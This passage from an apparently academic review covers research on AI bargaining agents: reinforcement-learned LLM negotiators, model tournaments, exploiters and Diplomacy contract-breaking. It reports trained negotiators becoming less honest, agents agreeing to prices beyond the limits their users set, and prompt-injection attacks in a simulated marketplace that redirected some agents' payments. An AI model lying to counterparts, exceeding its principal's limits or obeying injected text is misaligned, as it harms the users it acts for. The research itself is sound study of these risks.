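Training one side moved prices sharply in its favour. When the buyer knew the seller's limit, training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus, which for the lamp would be 18. When the seller knew more, training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. With CISPO, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

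When both roles trained together, prices moved in the seller's favour, fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and the total gain fell by as much as 14% of the available surplus. In one condition, the seller gained 15% of the surplus and the buyer lost 22%. As with Sunder and colleagues' selfish contract negotiators, both roles used the same weights, but the policy could behave differently in each role.

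The models also became less honest. GPT-5.2, judging with access to both sides' true limits, rated their claims from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. Training only the seller lowered its rating by up to 0.72, and joint training lowered the seller's by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO when neither side knew the other's limit. A second judge from another company agreed closely on which experiments produced more honesty, but drew the line between misleading and lying in a different place. The training penalized departures from the original model, but this didn't prevent the decline in honesty. Staying close to a general language model doesn't guarantee honest or human-like bargaining.

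Miceli-Barone and colleagues also removed the messages and left only the prices. The trained buyer lost nearly all of its price advantage, so that advantage depended on its messages. This result gives some indirect support to Liu and colleagues' claim about persuasion, although the models and rules differ. The trained seller kept its price advantage without messages, but in one condition it reached a deal in only 2.5% of its negotiations, down from 63%. It had learned to make aggressive offers and apparently needed conversation to get them accepted.

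*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* shows what can happen when two models that start out cooperative learn together. In one of its games, two players divide coins that are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player has part of the information about who values the coins more. The players send one message each and then state how many coins they claim. If the claims add up to more than the coins available, the program divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Over repeated rounds, the players do best by telling the truth and letting whoever values the coins more take them.

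With ordinary GRPO, models from several families learned to claim all the coins, even after telling each other the truth about their information. They earned 27.5 points per round, compared with 49.9 for models trained on the sum of both scores. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models started out more cooperative but lost this tendency during training. A language model's human-like cooperativeness is only a starting point, and it disappears if the reward favours something else.

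Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method described earlier, brought the average in the coin game to 41.6, but two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. Practice with older copies didn't produce cooperation without the method's extra term, and in a related game without messages, the method also failed without the older copies. Talks can't collapse in either game, so both leave out the main risk of hard bargaining.

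Other recent work pairs models with copies of themselves in looser forms of negotiation. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains models by self-play on several language games, including one in which two players split a fixed sum under hidden constraints. It also uses a Gemini model as an outside opponent. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) has a model practise with a frozen copy of its current version, but the two argue over conflicting values rather than divide a surplus.

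### Few tests with people

Only Liao and colleagues tested their trained models with people. The 2026 studies of the buyer, the two-stage Qwen3 models, the small sellers and the jointly trained pair all used other language models as opponents, and Bergemann and colleagues list the lack of human opponents as a limitation.

Some recent work still uses human data. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset based on human preferences to prompt and fine-tune bargaining models. This teaches a model what people approve of in a negotiation, but it doesn't give the model a partner who can walk out. In *PieArena* (2026), students did bargain with language models, and one classroom exercise produced 89 completed sessions with a 92.1% agreement rate. But that study compared a basic agent with one that had extra scaffolding around the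 model, and did not test reinforcement learning on bargaining.

Liu and colleagues' buyer opens at $10 for a product listed at $70, and it already fails to reach a deal in a quarter of its negotiations with an unfamiliar model. In 2017, people refused about a third of the deals with a reward-trained agent that kept repeating its demands. The missing experiment is to have the newer buyer negotiate with people who are free to leave. A few hundred negotiations would show whether its language keeps them from leaving, and would be fairly cheap to run.

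## People, language models and optimising programs in the same games

The language models in the previous section practised bargaining before their tests. A model that bargains on somebody's behalf has often had no such practice, and relies on human text, its developer's general training and its instructions. Several research groups have compared language models with people, with purpose-built programs and with each other. None of these models had trained for the game beforehand.

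### A trading game with three kinds of player

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares 216 people with two language models and a program written for the game. Each game has three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. The players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, with nine proposals per game. The other two players answer at the same time, and if both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade. A player's score is the increase in the value of their chips.

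The people were online workers who played two games in groups of three and were paid their gain from one of the games in cash. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro (both from May 2024) or the purpose-built program. Every group contained only one kind of player.

The program is Bayesian, meaning it assigns a probability to every set of values the other players might have and updates these probabilities when those players accept or refuse trades. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, assuming the others accept any trade that benefits them.

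Suppose the program values red at $0.80 in the two-colour game and wants ten red chips. These are some of its options on the first turn:

| Offer for ten red chips | Gain if accepted | Chance that someone accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 green | $5.00 | 40% | $1.98 |
| 8 green | $4.00 | 56% | $2.22 |
| 10 green | $3.00 | 69% | $2.07 |

It offers eight green chips, although that offer will fail 44% of the time. If both players refuse, it infers that each values red at $0.40 or more. The even swap is worth only 15 cents less on average, so the exact price matters little here. The quantity matters far more, since swapping one green chip for one red would gain about 21 cents on average.

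Qian and colleagues measured each group's total gain against the largest total possible without leaving any player worse off. The last three rows cover the three-colour game.

| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gain, two colours | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| Share of possible gain, three colours | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| Share of possible gain, four colours | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |
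| Proposer's gain per accepted trade | $1.21 | $0.44 | $0.33 | $3.17 |
| Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades | 1.04 | 1.77 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Chips offered per chip requested, rejected trades | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.78 |

People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals in all three versions. The program's lead over people could easily be due to chance in the two-colour version, but it is clear in the three- and four-colour versions.

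### How similar totals hide different trades

GPT-4o usually offered far more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The swaps people proposed were more even, and people refused offers more often. The two groups' totals could still match because a group's total doesn't depend on who gets the better price.

Suppose two players both value a green chip at $0.50, but one values a blue chip at $0.20 and the other at $0.90. Moving five blue chips from the first player to the second creates $3.50 in total, however many green chips the second pays. If the price is five green chips, the first player gains $1.50 and the second $2.00. If the first player asks for only three, the gains are $0.50 and $3.00. A generous proposal therefore doesn't reduce the group's total gain, and among copies of the same model, the proposer benefits from the same generosity when another copy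 proposes. With a partner that wasn't generous in turn, it would earn the proposer less.

The same reasoning casts some doubt on the description of the Bayesian program as a hard bargainer. Its proposals were tougher than people's and often failed, but the ones that succeeded had nearly the same ratio of chips as people's successful proposals. It still gained more than twice as much per trade as people did, probably mainly because it traded more chips at once and chose better colours. That also explains why its groups had the highest totals.

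The program also benefited from playing against copies of itself, because its assumption that other players accept every profitable trade was then exactly right. People sometimes refuse a profitable trade that seems unfair, and the program cannot represent that. Qian and colleagues doubt that its success would carry over to real negotiations, especially repeated ones that depend on trust. This program was not trained, but a self-play agent that has only played against compliant copies of itself has a similar weakness.

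Players who trade too readily can miss better deals, even among friendly partners. In one example from the paper, a player who valued blue chips at $0.30 and red chips at $0.10 gave up nine red for nine blue and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue for ten red, which would have gained the first player $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues call this forced regret, and found a lot of it among the GPT-4o agents, which committed their chips early.

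The researchers interpret people's even swaps as a sign of fairness. The players were anonymous strangers with little reason to protect a reputation, and some wrote afterwards that they had tried to be fair. But 112 of the players' descriptions of their strategy mentioned maximising profit, while 56 mentioned collaboration. Swapping equal numbers of chips is also an easy rule to follow when the other side's values are hidden. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered exactly one chip for one chip about 90% of the time. The researchers attribute this to lazy, repetitive output rather than a sense of fairness.

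Qian and colleagues suggest that the language models' generosity comes from training on cooperative conversations, from caution, or from a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. Some of it may also be poor arithmetic. The models were told to propose only trades that made them money, yet in the two-colour game Gemini's accepted proposals cost it about 30 cents each on average. People's screens showed them what a proposal would be worth before they sent it. The printed instructions for the models include that calculation when a model answers an offer, but not when it makes one. Asking the models to draft three proposals and pick the best barely changed the results.

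These models are old by now. *PieArena* tested more recent ones on business-school negotiation cases, in 167 sessions with human negotiators and more than 25,000 between language agents. It found that several agents did as well as the student negotiators or better.

### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

In December 2026 Yale University publicised an analysis of which AI model does better when two negotiate with each other. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relayed the announcement, which didn't name the models. The figures match those from a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, ran alongside the training experiments described earlier.

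Five models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each of the 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 products. In 400 cases the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a profitable deal existed, and in the other 200 it didn't. The seller posted the first price, and the talks lasted at most ten rounds. These are the results for the 400 cases, with failed negotiations counted as zero in the "overall" columns:

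| Model | Buyer's share of surplus, per deal | Buyer, overall | Seller's share of surplus, per deal | Seller, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share and had the highest agreement rate in both roles, at 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. This combination needs explaining because the earlier dialogue agents that learned to demand more usually closed fewer deals with people.

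As seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55% of the remaining distance to its limit each round, more than any other seller. For the lamp from the first section, which the seller values at 60, a seller following these averages would ask 182, then 115, then 85. A seller that opened at 120 and conceded at the same rate would then ask 87 and 72. The high opening lets o3 make large concessions and still end with a good price. As buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

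By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as buyer, giving up 67% of its remaining room per round. This did not get it more deals. It stopped after fewer rounds than the others and closed only 86.4% of its negotiations. It did worst when its limit was low and there was little to share, getting 17% of the surplus in the lowest fifth of cases and 30% in the highest.

Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's approach as price discrimination, in which a seller charges each buyer as much as that buyer will pay. The seller doesn't know the buyer's limit, but can gauge the buyer's resistance by making a series of falling offers. This explanation fits the results, but five models are too few to establish which behaviour produced the gains, and the tournament didn't test o3 with a lower opening offer.

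They also attribute part of the sellers' larger share to the rule that the seller names the first price. That rule can't fully explain the sellers' share, which varied between models. When DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself, the split was almost even, with 51.5% going to the seller. When o3 bargained with itself, the seller got 67.7%. How much the seller gains from naming the first price depends on what that price is.

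### What the ranking reveals about training

As seller, o3 earned 73.6%, while GPT-4.1, a model from the same company that doesn't reason at length before answering, earned 54.9%. O3's training to reason in this way may explain its lead. But the two models may also differ in size, in the text they learned from and in the other stages of their training, and we can't separate these causes by comparing their scores. The training studies in the previous section are better suited to this because they compare one model before and after a known change.

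The models' instructions also make the results harder to interpret. Bergemann and colleagues told every model to open aggressively, make smaller concessions as it approached its limit and leave when no good deal was available, so their ranking partly measures how well each model follows expert advice. Qian and colleagues gave their models little beyond the rules and the aim of making money. Because the instructions differed, o3's hard bargaining and GPT-4o's generosity don't show that newer models are naturally tougher.

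Response speed can also affect how much a language model earns. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) placed nine language models of different sizes in a market with rule-based, optimising and learned rivals. A model that repeatedly took more than 90 seconds to respond forfeited that day's negotiation, however well it had bargained.

The five models in the tournament had the same advice but opened and conceded quite differently, so learning from human text does not give every model the same way of bargaining. It also does not guarantee human-like bargaining. In the trading game, GPT-4o matched people's totals with offers that people rarely made. An agent trained to imitate records of people playing that game would probably have copied their even swaps.

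### One model with many instructions

In a competition organised at MIT, all the agents used the same model but had different instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Entrants could first watch their agents haggle over a used lamp and negotiate a rental agreement. The final round used a chair sale, a different rental negotiation and a job offer, so a prompt tailored to the practice cases would be of limited use. Each agent negotiated with every other agent.

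The organisers judged agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value the two sides created, how the other side felt afterwards and how few turns they needed. The 2025 manuscript covers about 120,000 negotiations, while the later journal article covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

To study the agents' styles, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs). They checked some of the scores against one researcher's ratings. They also estimated the effect of dominance (assertiveness).

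- Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals and left the other side more satisfied, both in the chair sale and in the negotiations with several issues.
- In the negotiations with several issues, they also created more value and earned more points, counting failures.
- Among completed deals only, warmer agents claimed less for themselves, and their advantage in creating value was no longer statistically significant.
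- More dominant agents claimed more in the deals they completed.

Warmth helped by raising the agreement rate, much as the soft agent in the first section earned less per deal but more overall. This does not necessarily conflict with the Yale tournament, where the most accommodating buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, closed the fewest deals. Warmth here is a property of the written instructions, while Gemini was accommodating in the prices it offered. An agent can be friendly and still hold its price, or concede quickly and then leave without a deal.

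Every agent ran on the same model, so differences in training can't explain these results, but differences in the prompts other than warmth might. The entrants wrote their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may also have given better advice on other matters. A cleaner test would add the same friendly sentences to a random half of the prompts.

The overall winner, NegoMate, followed a preparation routine before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, it was prompted to analyse its role, decide how much each issue mattered and set the point at which it would walk away. A few other entrants tried to plant commands in the opposing agent's instructions, a kind of attack covered in the next section.

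The manuscript also reports 1,550 negotiations between the agents and 259 people, fewer than the organisers wanted for a reliable ranking. People's ratings of the experience correlated at 0.54 with ratings by AI counterparts. An AI counterpart's satisfaction is therefore a rough guide to a person's, but the correlation doesn't show whether people would accept the same deals.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) varied models and instructions in repeated simulations of a book-trading market, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

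### Stronger models against weaker ones

When the two sides use different models, the person with the weaker one can get a worse price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail price negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. Some agents also exceeded the limits they were given. For example, one agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone priced at about $1,000, although the buyer wanted to spend $500.

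How much a 2% difference in price matters depends on the surplus, which is the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits. On a $500 phone, 2% is $10, which is a quarter of the surplus if the limits are $40 apart and a fortieth if they are $400 apart.

In the Yale tournament, the buyer's share of the surplus varied widely with the models used. When o3 was the seller, an o3 buyer kept 32.3% of the surplus and a Gemini 2.5 Flash buyer kept 11.6%. For the lamp, with limits of 60 and 100, they would pay about 87 and 95 respectively. At the other extreme, o3 kept 61.8% when it bought from DeepSeek-V3.

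The weaker side sometimes accepted a loss. When no profitable deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a price below its own limit 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. When selling to a copy of itself, o3 never went below its limit. A strict numerical check on a seller's offers could prevent these losses without making it a better bargainer.

Newer models still differ a good deal. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business and buy stock from the same suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the largest part of the available bargaining range, 81%, and Kimi K2.6 the smallest, 60%. Nearly every negotiation with an honest supplier that a model finished ended in a deal, so price separated the models much more than agreement did. (About 11% of negotiations that models opened during the year were simply abandoned, and the agreement rate leaves them out.)

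The suppliers followed six patterns of behaviour, and a model's rank could change by as many as thirteen places depending on which pattern it faced. Unlike the paired agents in the Yale tournament, the models could choose their suppliers. The suppliers that conceded least made up 11% of the honest suppliers but received less than 5% of the money spent with honest suppliers.

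## Attempts to exploit trained bargainers

A bargaining agent can be exploited in two ways, and an agent that is safe from one can still be vulnerable to the other. An opponent may gain by departing from the play the agent expects, and the usual measure of exploitability counts this gain. An opponent may also commit to a large demand and refuse to lower it, which may push the agent down to a very small share.

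In the demand game from earlier, both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. Suppose an agent always demands 3 and its partner normally demands 5. The partner can gain two points by switching to 7, so the agent is exploitable in the usual sense, but it still gets its 3. Now suppose an agent that keeps learning faces an opponent who demands 9 in every round. The agent learns to demand 1, because no other demand earns it anything. Neither side can then gain by changing its demand, so exploitability is zero even though the agent gets only a tenth of the points.

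This takes a while, but it benefits the stubborn opponent. Suppose the agent uses exponential weights, the no-regret algorithm described earlier, tuned for 10,000 rounds and starting with all eleven demands equally likely. It demands 1 about half the time after 1,500 rounds and 99% of the time after 4,500. The stubborn opponent averages about 7.7 points over the whole run, even though most of the early deals fail. The agent averages 0.84. Its best fixed demand would have earned 1, so its regret is only 0.16 points per round, which is within the algorithm's guarantee.

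An agent that always demands 5 can't be pushed down like this, but it also gets nothing from anyone who insists on 6.

### Training an exploiter

Bakhtin and colleagues tested how much an opponent could gain against DORA, their self-play agent for two-player Diplomacy, by freezing it and training new agents to beat it. DORA had averaged 78% over 26 games against top players, even though they could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. One exploiter treated DORA as a black box and learned by a standard actor-critic method. Another started as a copy of DORA's networks and continued DORA's training, except that on each turn it estimated DORA's likely moves, held those fixed, and looked for the best reply instead of an equilibrium.

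| Exploiter | Win rate against DORA | Win rate when DORA searched for extra moves |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box actor-critic | 77.0% | Not tested |
| Copy of DORA, learning only to judge positions | 65.7% | 60.5% |
| Copy of DORA, also learning which moves to consider | 90.5% | 85.8% |

In the last column, DORA also looked for better variations on its network's proposed moves during play, as it had during training. This lowered the exploiter's win rate by about five points, so good moves that the network had overlooked explain some, but not most, of DORA's weakness.

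The 90.5% is a lower bound, since a better exploiter might win more. The black-box method alone would have given 77%. However, the strongest exploiter had help that few real opponents would get. It started from DORA's networks and could calculate DORA's probabilities before each move. The top players, who had only their practice games, lost.

Bakhtin and colleagues aren't surprised that a superhuman agent is this easy to beat. An exploiter facing a fixed target doesn't have to keep its play unpredictable, so its task is much easier than playing well against everyone.

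The result only partly carries over to bargaining. Two-player Diplomacy is zero-sum, so DORA loses whatever the exploiter gains. In the demand game, the partner that switches from 5 to 7 gains two unclaimed points, and the agent loses nothing. An opponent can also demand all 10 points and leave almost any agent with nothing, without gaining anything itself. A measure of the opponent's gain misses this harm. As the 9–1 split shows, an agent can also have zero exploitability and still do badly. A bargaining test should therefore report the target's score as well as the exploiter's.

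The method itself does carry over, and so does the warning that beating experts is weak evidence of safety against a purpose-built opponent.

### What an opponent can extract from a learner

DORA couldn't adapt while the exploiter trained. An agent that keeps learning can adapt, but an opponent who knows how it learns can steer it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much such an opponent can get over many rounds.

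Deng and colleagues use the Stackelberg value as their benchmark. This is the most a player can earn by announcing a policy, possibly a randomised one, and letting the other side choose its best reply. In the demand game it is 9, as long as the other side always asks for at least one point. They prove that, under mild assumptions about the game, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. The proof uses essentially the same strategy as the stubborn opponent. The opponent plays the policy it would have announced in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the best one, and the learner finds that reply.

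The opponent can get no more than the Stackelberg value in a constant-sum game or when the learner has only two actions. In a constant-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the ordinary value of the game, so the learner loses nothing by being predictable. But in some other games, an opponent can get more than the Stackelberg value from "mean-based" learners, which nearly always pick the action with the highest total payoff so far. Many popular algorithms, including exponential weights, are mean-based.

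The example below adapts one from Deng and colleagues, using a fixed payoff of 0.1 where theirs shrinks towards zero. The opponent picks the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent profits only when Bottom meets Right. If it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns nothing on average even when the learner picks Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

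Over 1,000 rounds against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total, it can do much better:

1. For 500 rounds it plays Top. The learner settles on Left. At the end of this stretch, Left would have earned 50 points in total, Right 0 and Middle −500.
2. It switches to Bottom. Left now loses a point per round, and after 50 rounds its total is back to zero.
3. For the last 450 rounds it keeps playing Bottom. The learner picks Right, because Middle is still making up its deficit of 500. The opponent earns 2 points every round.

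The opponent finishes with 900 points, or 0.9 per round, and the learner finishes with zero. No single action would have earned the learner more over the whole run, so it has no regret.

A stricter standard called swap regret reveals the mistake. For each action, it measures how much more the learner would have earned by switching to another action in all the rounds where it chose that one. In the 450 rounds where the learner played Right, Middle would have earned it 450 more points. Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value against a learner without swap regret. But Hartline points out that games with private information or several moves need even stronger safeguards, and most negotiations have both. In one pricing game he reviews, a seller who manipulates a mean-based buyer can take the entire surplus.

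Even a perfect safeguard of this type would do little to help the agent facing a demand of 9, because it caps the opponent at the Stackelberg value, which is nine tenths of the total in the demand game.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that when two learners without swap regret play each other, at least one of them could earn substantially more by committing, in almost every game that lacks an equilibrium in fixed, non-random actions. The demand game has many such equilibria, but the same is true there because commitment against a learner is worth 9 to either player, and they can't both be getting 9 already. If both commit to 9, however, neither gets anything. The committing player also has to know what to commit to. The paper shows that if this player starts out not knowing the game, the number of rounds it needs to find its best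 commitment can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

### Misleading one's own agent

A user can get some of the benefits of commitment without changing the agent's algorithm. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) consider users who each enter their costs or values into a no-regret agent, which then plays many rounds for them. The agent uses this information to find good replies, but the report also affects what the other agent learns to do, so telling the truth may not be best.

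In the clearest example, two firms choose how much to produce. Each unit costs 0.5 to make, and the market price is 1 minus the firms' total output. Each firm reports a cost to its own agent, and the agents' average play settles at the equilibrium for the reported costs. The profits below are calculated from the true cost.

| Costs reported by firms A and B | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A and B |
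|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (true) | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.028 and 0.028 |
| 0.375 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.020 and 0.020 |

When firm A understates its cost, its agent produces too much, and firm B's agent learns to cut back. A gains about an eighth and B loses almost half. If both firms choose their reports strategically, they end up in the last row, where neither can do better by changing its report alone and both earn less than if they had been honest. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, though, strategic misreporting leaves both users better off.

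Their analysis covers games in which the agents' average play has one predictable result. Bargaining usually has many possible results, but it has a clear counterpart. A user who would accept 1 point can turn the agent into the stubborn opponent by telling it to walk away from anything below 9. If both users do this, their agents reach no deal.

### Breaking agreements

In Diplomacy, a player can also exploit others by making an agreement and then ignoring it. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), using agents that exchange formal contracts. The agents' networks had first imitated human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. The networks stayed fixed during negotiation, and no people played in the games.

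The researchers tried two kinds of contract. In a peace contract, two players promise not to attack each other for a turn. In a detailed contract, they agree on every order each will give next. An agent simulates the next turn with and without a deal, and uses the Nash bargaining solution to look for deals that help both sides. Agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones with detailed contracts, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts.

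That advantage depended on everyone keeping their word. Kramár and colleagues added "deviators", which sign a contract, assume the partner will honour it, and then choose whatever move is best for themselves. Deviators won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators.

The honest agents needed a response, and the team tried two. Some agents simply refused to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Others imposed sanctions. From the moment of the betrayal, they chose moves to maximise

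own chance of winning − deviator's chance of winning.

When most of the players were prepared to impose sanctions, deviators won less often than they did.

Kramár and colleagues then built an exploiter for the sanctioning agents. It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a betrayal is large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is small enough. They tuned these two thresholds over tens of thousands of games for each setting. The best version won 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with detailed ones. In a seven-player game, 1.7% is roughly the difference between winning 14.5% of games and 14.3%. To gain even this small advantage, the exploiter had to honour at least 99.7% of its contracts. With peace contracts, it typically broke a contract around turn 82, in games that lasted 101 turns on average. Human players also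 often save their betrayals for late in the game.

The exploiter gained little, but it had only two adjustable numbers. It was far simpler than the networks that beat DORA, and a stronger exploiter might find better moments to cheat. Imposing sanctions also hurts an agent's own results. Kramár and colleagues found that the sanctioning population was close to an equilibrium but not at one, so agents that kept learning might drift into cheating or stop punishing cheats.

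This defence would be hard to carry over to ordinary haggling. The contracts were formal and every order was public, so nobody could dispute a breach. Breaches are much harder to detect in free text, as Wongkamjan and colleagues found with Cicero's games, and an agent that punished every suspected breach would punish many honest partners. A single sale may also end before the agent can retaliate.

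### Weak points of language models

Tests of language models mostly use fixed tactics that researchers wrote in advance. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market developed largely at Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had some models act for customers who wanted a meal or a contractor and others act for the businesses. The customers' agents searched, asked questions, received proposals and paid.

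Every model chose the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for being first, although it was 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%). A business facing such customers would gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

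Taking the first acceptable offer isn't necessarily a mistake, since waiting gains nothing if the offers are equally good. A separate experiment gives a stronger sign of harm. When the search tool returned a hundred businesses instead of three, the restaurant customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals, but they didn't isolate this cause.

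Some businesses were also allowed to lie in their descriptions, with false credentials, invented popularity or alarming claims about competitors. Others used prompt injection, planting text that looks like an instruction to the model. This can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the other side's messages as one stream of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though strongly worded injections had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and injections often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. These models are now a year or more old, so the ranking matters less than the size of the differences.

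*PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, checks each model for first-offer bias and treats its preferences about price and quality as measurable only if it passes. Training may reduce the bias. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, three buyers open with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The untrained seller pursues the highest bidder and misses another buyer who could pay up to $40.11. The seller trained by reinforcement learning quotes its list price of $34.99 to all three before settling on one.

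Opening offers also affect the final terms when there is only one partner. Oh and colleagues had sellers open at $550 or $520 for the same camera, and the higher opening generally led to a higher final price. Prices were lower still when the buyer opened. In supply contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that the buyer's opening payment terms correlated with the final terms at 0.73 for one type of buyer and 0.48 for another. The camera experiment is better evidence, because a buyer in the supply contracts who bargains hard might both open low and finish low without the opening affecting the result.

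The models' difficulty seems to lie in using information about the other side rather than understanding it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about their partner's preferences. The agents represented these preferences accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably use them to get something in return for a concession. The final deals depended more on the opening offers than on what the two sides valued. Telling the agents to spell out each trade before making an offer didn't make the deals more efficient.

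Emotional pressure can also work. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents that pretended to be desperate raised their payoffs by 20%. Training for reward seems to help agents resist such pressure. The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues kept a positive average reward against sellers told to beg or threaten, but those sellers hadn't learned how to beat it.

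The freight system has a more direct defence, which is that a conventional program calculates every price and the language model handles only the wording, so a sad story can't change the offer. But the program may be predictable. An opponent who worked out its concession rule could wait for the best price, much as Chang's learner did with opponents that conceded on a timetable.

### Which agents have faced a trained exploiter

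Many bargaining agents learned by practising against a frozen partner, such as Lewis and colleagues' imitator. This training in effect tested whether the partner could be exploited. Researchers seldom freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent against it.

| How the agent trained | Test with a trained exploiter |
|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch | DORA, in two-player Diplomacy |
| Imitation of people | Dialogue imitators used as practice partners; SearchBot, in seven-player Diplomacy |
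| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Kramár and colleagues' sanctioning agents, with two tuned thresholds |
| Best response to a human model | A partial case, from Chawla and colleagues |
| Anchored self-play | None found |
| Population training with the Nash bargaining solution | None found |
| Language models trained to bargain for reward | None found |

SearchBot took several seconds per move, so its exploiter practised against a faster network that imitated it. Chawla and colleagues weren't looking for weaknesses, but a selfish agent in their study learned to give way while training against a stubborn, frozen agent. That stubbornness protected the frozen agent's share, but it also made the agent lose deals with people.

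The gap for anchored self-play is probably the most interesting. Diplodocus and Cicero choose their moves assuming that other players behave roughly like people who also want to win. An exploiter could learn to look like such a player until an unusual move would do the most damage. Cicero's human opponents had only a few games to find a weakness, while a trained exploiter could have millions.

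## Bargaining agents in real markets

A trained exploiter can play millions of practice games because losing one has no real consequences. In a real market, every practice offer involves somebody's goods or money, so an agent can't learn by trial and error on that scale. Researchers have instead either trained an agent in a simulation fitted to market records or given a general-purpose language model instructions and let it bargain without special practice.

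### Learning from eBay's records

Some eBay sellers allow haggling through a feature called Best Offer. The seller posts a list price, a buyer can pay it or propose a lower one, and each side may make up to three offers. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020), Backus, Blake and colleagues published records of more than 88 million such listings, over 25 million of them with back-and-forth bargaining. Traders in a stronger position typically got better outcomes, as economic theory predicts. Buyers and sellers also tended to split the difference between their prices, which looks more like a norm of fairness.

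In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Green and Plunkett (2023) used these records to fit a neural network that predicts when buyers arrive, what they offer and how sellers reply, given the listing and the offers so far. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning to bargain with these simulated traders, as either the buyer or the seller. It could bargain with millions of them in a couple of days. The agent therefore learned something close to a best response to the model of human traders, and no real trader took part in its training.

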